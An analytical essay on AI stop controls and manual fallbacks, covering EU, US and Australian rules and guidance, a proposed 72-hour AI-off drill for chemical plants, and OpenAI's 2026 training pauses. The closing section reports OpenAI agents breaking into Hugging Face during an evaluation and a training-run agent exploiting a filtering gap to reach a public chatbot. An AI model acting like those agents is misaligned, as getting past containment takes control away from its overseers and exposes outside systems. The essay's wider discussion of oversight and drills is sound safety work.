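*AI Mode Switcher*, from a catalogue of AI designs by Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, describes such a stop control by itself. The switch lets a user turn off the AI part of a system at any moment. CSIRO lists two drawbacks. Repeated switching can disrupt a system that has to respond in real time, and performance depends heavily on the parts that aren't AI. In a company, those parts include employees, and the switch does nothing to keep employees in practice.

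### Rules about switching off

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, sorts emergency patients by urgency, or helps keep water and electricity supplies safe. Companies that build these systems must design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them in a safe state with a button or similar control. Another article requires organizations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

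A hospital could comply with Article 14 and still have nobody ready to sort patients when it stops its triage system. Other laws may require the hospital to have an emergency plan, but this one doesn't. It requires competence in overseeing the AI, and a nurse can be good at that without being able to triage a full waiting room alone. Article 15 mentions backup plans as one way to make a system robust, but the backup doesn't have to involve people.

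Article 14 doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but amendments published in July moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Those uses include the examples above. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028 as the date for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, written when the changes were still a proposal, lists human oversight among the duties affected.

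The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. In a provision called Manage 2.4, NIST recommends that organizations have ways to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems that don't perform as intended, and that staff know who is responsible for doing so. NIST's suggested actions, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *MANAGE-2.4*, include setting thresholds for switching systems off, regularly reviewing plans for backup systems, and deciding what a repaired system must achieve before it is used again. This goes further than Article 14 because it also covers how to keep work going when an AI system is switched off. But the backup could be another AI system, and an organization can review its plan every year without ever testing it.

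The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, revised in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Trained operators must have clear procedures for turning a weapon's functions on and off, and the military must test the weapon realistically. The directive doesn't require a unit to show that it can fight without the autonomous functions. Such a requirement would be pointless for some weapons. A Patriot crew, for example, can't approve each shot fast enough under heavy missile attack. Where people are too slow to do a task at all, a rule can reasonably require a stop control and careful limits on when to use the system, but not a manual fallback.

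A legal requirement to involve a person can also make a company think it has a fallback when it doesn't. The protocol that Rodríguez Arias and colleagues designed for banks includes a measure of "automation debt", which is the share of the working time in a process that goes to automated tasks:

ρ = minutes of automated work / total minutes of work.

The protocol gives a warning when ρ reaches 0.80, unless regulation requires a person to be involved in at least one of the remaining tasks. In one example, a bank has automated four of the five tasks in granting a loan. AI also does the fifth, underwriting, but a person supervises it because the law requires the bank to explain refusals. This supervision cancels the warning, on the grounds that the bank still has a point from which it could recover.

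The supervisor might never have underwritten a loan, though. The legal requirement helps because the bank can't cut the job, so it has someone it could train. But the bank should keep the warning on until it has tested whether that person can do the work.

### Guidance on keeping the work going

After the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, some members of the US Congress wanted to know whether older kinds of control could protect American utilities. The Securing Energy Infrastructure Act, which became law in December 2019 as part of the annual defence bill, set up a two-year pilot programme in which national laboratories and volunteer companies would study ways to protect the most important energy systems, including "analog and nondigital control systems". The Act also led to a national strategy, which the Department of Energy published in 2022. The strategy encourages engineers to design systems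 so that a cyberattack can't cause the worst kinds of damage, but neither it nor the Act requires utilities to keep any manual switches.

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. They recommend failsafes that "revert to traditional automation or manual" for every process that uses AI, and thresholds for going back to systems without AI. They also want vendor contracts to give the operator control over when to disable AI features. Staff should learn to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a voltage reading or what they can see and hear.

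This is good advice, and it covers the equipment, information and authority that manual work requires. But the guidance is voluntary, and the agencies don't recommend a drill with the AI off. Their worked example is a fictional company that wants AI to predict generator failures and aims to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. The company sets no target for how well its staff could spot a failing generator by themselves. A real company that copied the example would measure the benefits of AI and miss the loss of skill that the same document warns about.

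The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *CI Fortify* (2025) sets a much harder goal for operators of critical infrastructure. They should be able to cut their vital systems off from the internet and every other network for three months while still providing critical services. Staff will probably have to do by hand any automated process that relies on those connections. The centre expects some operators to struggle at first, partly because of staffing. Norsk Hydro's staff worked around the clock for a few weeks after its ransomware attack, and that would be much harder to sustain for three months.

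CISA launched an American version in 2026. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the goal is for operators to run safely in isolation "for weeks to months", and they should assume that their vendors and internet connections will be unreliable in a conflict. Crowell & Moring's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*, a law firm's analysis, adds that remote monitoring, cloud-hosted tools and business networks may all be unavailable at once.

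In more detailed guidance from July 2026, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) recommends that operators first identify the systems they need to provide the critical service, then identify their most important customers and set a target for serving them, such as a number of megawatts. Later, they should write a plan for cutting connections in stages, with the trigger for each stage decided in advance. In the centre's example, a fictional electricity company first ends remote access for off-site staff and finally isolates its vital systems completely. The centre recommends periodic tests that isolate all the vital systems, because a test of only some of them may miss a dependency. WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* encourages American water utilities to run such tests and keep a paper copy of the plan.

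An isolation test is also an AI-off drill if the plant's AI runs on a vendor's computers, because disconnecting the plant cuts off the AI. But if the AI runs inside the plant's own network, it keeps working, and the plant could pass the test without anyone doing the AI's job by hand. The guidance doesn't set a length for the tests. A utility is unlikely to disconnect for three months just to practise, so a test will probably cover only the first hours or days and won't show whether the plant could manage for longer.

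At least one binding rule already requires proof of a fallback. Under the North American reliability standard EOP-008, organizations that control the transmission grid must test their backup control arrangements every year, record how long the switch takes, and run on the backup for at least two hours. The backup is normally another set of computers, so the test provides little evidence about manual work. But the standard shows that a regulator can require a timed demonstration in an industry where failure does great damage.

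| Text | Switching off | Keeping the work going | Proof | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Required | Not required | None for manual work | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| NIST, Manage 2.4 | Recommended | Backup systems recommended | Regular review of plans | No |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Required | Not required | Tests of the weapon | Yes, for the US military |
| Securing Energy Infrastructure Act | Not covered | Studied | None | No duty on utilities |
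| CISA guidance on AI | Recommended | Recommended | None for manual work | No |
| CI Fortify | Isolation of networks | Recommended for three months | Periodic isolation tests | No |
| EOP-008 | Not covered | Backup control required | Yearly two-hour test | Yes |

American operators may soon face more binding rules, though probably on matters more basic than manual drills. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reports that an industry coalition wants minimum security standards for operational technology owned by federal agencies. The coalition cited attacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 states. Many of the affected devices had default passwords or none, and it is reasonable to fix those before paying for drills. Operators may also get less help with the voluntary guidance, because CISA is rolling back services that support them, according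 to *CISA Cuts Critical Infrastructure Security Resources* (Alger, 2026).

### Seventy-two hours without AI

A 2026 proposal would require chemical plants to demonstrate their fallback by having staff run the plant for 72 hours without AI, within agreed safety and quality limits. The staff would still have the ordinary control system, the alarms, and the separate safety systems that shut equipment down if the pressure or temperature gets too high. They would lose the AI's functions, typically choosing settings, sorting alarms and predicting breakdowns.

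The plant would decide in advance what should trigger a switch to manual. One trigger is a fault in the AI or its data, such as a failed sensor or settings that make the process swing back and forth. Another is a reading close to the point where the safety systems would act. The third is an operator seeing that the AI's advice doesn't match the instruments, or the security team suspecting that someone has tampered with the AI. If any of these happens, staff turn the AI off or limit it to giving advice.

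The operator at the controls could switch the AI off without asking anyone. The shift supervisor would decide how long to leave it off, and security staff would investigate but could not veto an urgent safety decision. These rules would have helped at Shady Grove in 1996, where the Metro controller was worried about the train's speed but didn't feel he could tell the driver to take over.

The plant would also limit how long staff can take to reach safe manual control. For example, they might have 30 minutes to stabilize the process, and a drill would test whether they can. Other measures include the error rate without AI and the share of staff who have taken part in a drill. Without that last measure, a plant could pass every year with the same few veterans.

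After an incident, staff would find the cause, check the data and the model, and bring the AI back in advisory mode first. Staff would keep running the unit while the AI made recommendations, and managers would compare those recommendations with what staff did. This tests the repaired AI before it can do damage, and it gives staff extra practice while managers are paying attention.

Seventy-two hours is somewhat arbitrary but long enough to be useful. It covers six 12-hour shifts, so the plant needs more than one competent crew, and tired people have to hand over properly. It is too short to test work that takes months, such as planning maintenance without the AI's forecasts.

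The case for running 72 hours without AI is also weaker for a plant that can shut down. Many chemical plants can, and their customers can often wait. But shutting down and starting up are among the more dangerous things a chemical plant does, so staff still need enough manual skill to do both safely. The requirement makes more sense for hospitals and power companies, which can't stop operating until the AI is working again.

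### A hypothetical distillation column

The proposal includes a tabletop exercise, in which people talk through an emergency without touching any equipment. The plant and the events are hypothetical.

The exercise concerns a distillation column, a tall vessel that separates a liquid mixture by boiling it. Substances that boil easily rise as vapour and the rest sink. Operators adjust heat, pressure and flows. A change can take a long time to have its full effect, so an impatient operator can easily overcorrect.

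In the scenario, AI has helped run the column for about three years, and the company credits it with higher output and fewer near misses. Then the AI starts recommending more aggressive settings, the readings swing, and the alarms contradict each other. Security staff also notice suspicious activity in the software that manages the AI. The operators declare an emergency and switch off the AI that chooses settings and the AI that sorts alarms, but leave the safety systems on.

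The participants first lose the dashboard that showed how close the column was to its limits. The list of alarms grows because nothing is filtering it. Newer staff aren't sure what the normal manual settings are, and coordination with neighbouring units slows because the AI used to handle it. One junior operator realises they have only seen the column run without the AI in training slides. The participants had assumed they could stabilise the column in 15 to 30 minutes, but conclude that it might take much longer.

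This is plausible, and the Finnish accountants also discovered jobs they hadn't known their software was doing. But whoever writes a tabletop exercise decides how it goes, so the scenario isn't evidence of how long a real crew would take. It is more useful for finding cheap fixes. A plant that ran this exercise could print the normal manual settings, set up a simple alarm ranking that doesn't need AI, and agree on how to phone the neighbouring units.

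In 2022 the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR let an AI system similar to the one in the scenario control distillation at a chemical plant for 35 days. Conventional automation had not been good enough for this part of the process, so staff had been adjusting the valves themselves and knew the manual job well when the AI took over. A yearly drill would show how long the plant keeps that skill, but there don't appear to be any published results of one.

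### The search for real drills

No company or government seems to have published the results of a full AI-off drill, including how long staff took to gain control and what errors they made. Some may have run one privately. A plant that does badly has good reasons not to publish its results, which would interest attackers, insurers and regulators.

The power industry has more experience with exercises, but they mostly test other things. In GridEx, held every two years, North American utilities respond to a scripted attack without affecting the live grid. The organizers publish lessons, mainly about communication and coordination. A large Department of Energy exercise in 2021 also revealed communication problems. Utilities show the results of their EOP-008 tests to auditors but don't normally publish them.

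In 2018 DARPA, the US military's research agency, had utility crews restart a small isolated grid on Plum Island, New York, while a team of hackers attacked it. The equipment was real, but no customers depended on it. This made the exercise more realistic than a drill in a conference room and much safer than one on the live grid, but few utilities could afford a separate grid for drills.

The closest thing to a published drill of this kind is the voyage USS Essex made without GPS or electronic charts, while sailors in another compartment watched the GPS and were ready to intervene.

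A chemical plant could copy that arrangement. The AI would keep running, but only a separate safety team could see its output. That team would step in if the process reached a limit agreed beforehand. The plant could also record what the AI would have done and compare it afterwards with what the operators did.

### Live systems and simulators

The lost output from a live drill may be fairly small. Suppose AI raises a plant's output by 5%. If the plant runs without it for 72 hours, it loses 5% of three days' production, or about 0.04% of a year's. If the staff can't run the plant without AI and it stands idle for all three days, it loses about 0.8%, but its managers have learned of an important weakness. The plant also has to pay for extra staff and the safety team.

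The risk of an accident is harder to estimate. If a drill has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a $50 million accident, that adds $50,000 to its average cost, which many large plants could accept. But the chance could be much higher with a crew that has never worked without AI, and nobody knows how much higher before the first drill. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster began during a test of whether the plant could power its cooling pumps in a blackout. It is an extreme case because the operators had disabled some of the safety systems, but it shows that testing a backup on a live system can cause the kind of accident the backup is meant to prevent.

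Simulators avoid this risk. Instructors can simulate faults that would be reckless to cause in a real plant, and a crew can repeat an exercise as often as it needs.

Repetition matters because a few passes prove very little. A crew that fails one time in ten still has a 66% chance of passing four drills in a row. Its chance of passing every drill falls below 5% only at 29 drills. No plant will run 29 live drills of 72 hours, but several crews could do 29 shorter simulator exercises within a year or two.

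Simulators are also limited because they include only the dependencies their designers know about. If the AI has been correcting a faulty sensor's readings for years without anyone noticing, the simulated plant will have a working sensor. A live drill would reveal the problem, which is also why the Australian centre wants operators to isolate everything together.

It makes sense to use both. A plant could start with a tabletop exercise, practise in a simulator until most crews pass, and then try one unit live for a few hours at a quiet time. It would work up to the full 72 hours only if the shorter drills went well. Managers should choose crews at random and add some faults the crews don't expect, because a drill with the best people on a calm day would make the plant look more capable than it is. In the simulator, instructors should also test whether operators switch the AI off when they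 should, because crews don't have to make that decision in a drill with an announced start time.

### OpenAI's pauses

AI laboratories have recently had to use their own stop controls. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then stopped running its most advanced models in research jobs that could execute code or reach the internet, and checked each job before letting it resume. The company also paused reinforcement learning, one kind of training, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. As of 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, along with many other jobs.

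On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run found a gap in the filtering and reached a public chatbot, when it should have had access only to a stored copy of the web. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's account. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had fixed the gap and tested the system further. About a week later, it delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026).

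Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported in late October that OpenAI had restarted training. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that OpenAI had also resumed internal use of its most advanced models and had barred internet access during their training.

A stop control has no effect until someone decides to use it, and at OpenAI that decision could take an hour if the limits it described in August still apply. OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting something worrying. Staff then had another 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and they were expected to pause the activity if they couldn't. The controls themselves also need drills. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported in its headline that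 an OpenAI kill switch had failed.

The pauses are good evidence that a leading laboratory can stop its most valuable work and accept a loss. OpenAI wrote in August that the stronger security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figure. A figure would help show how much a company loses to its rivals when it pauses alone.

They don't show that OpenAI can do its research without AI. Nobody can train a model by hand, so that work stopped. People could take over other jobs that agents do, such as writing code, running experiments and looking for security holes. But the September pause covered only the most capable models, so staff could presumably still use older ones, and OpenAI hasn't published how much work they got done. No other laboratory appears to have shown that its research can continue without its agents either.

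A laboratory may not need to show that for all its research, because most experiments can wait, but it needs people who can investigate an incident, repair the security and watch whatever is still running. This could become difficult, because OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. If the laboratory pauses its models because it doesn't trust them, and only those models can check the repair, it has to rely on them to decide whether they are safe to switch back on. The Washington Metro had a similar problem when its manual drivers depended on the faulty track circuits. An older model or another company's model would be a more independent check, but could share some of the same faults.

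A laboratory could test how well its staff work without agents with fairly little lost working time. It could plant a security flaw in a copy of its research system and ask two randomly chosen groups of engineers to find and fix it, one with agents and one without. It could also have some research teams work without agents for a week and count how many experiments they finish. If 5% of the staff worked without agents for one week a year and got nothing done, the laboratory would lose about 0.1% of its working time.
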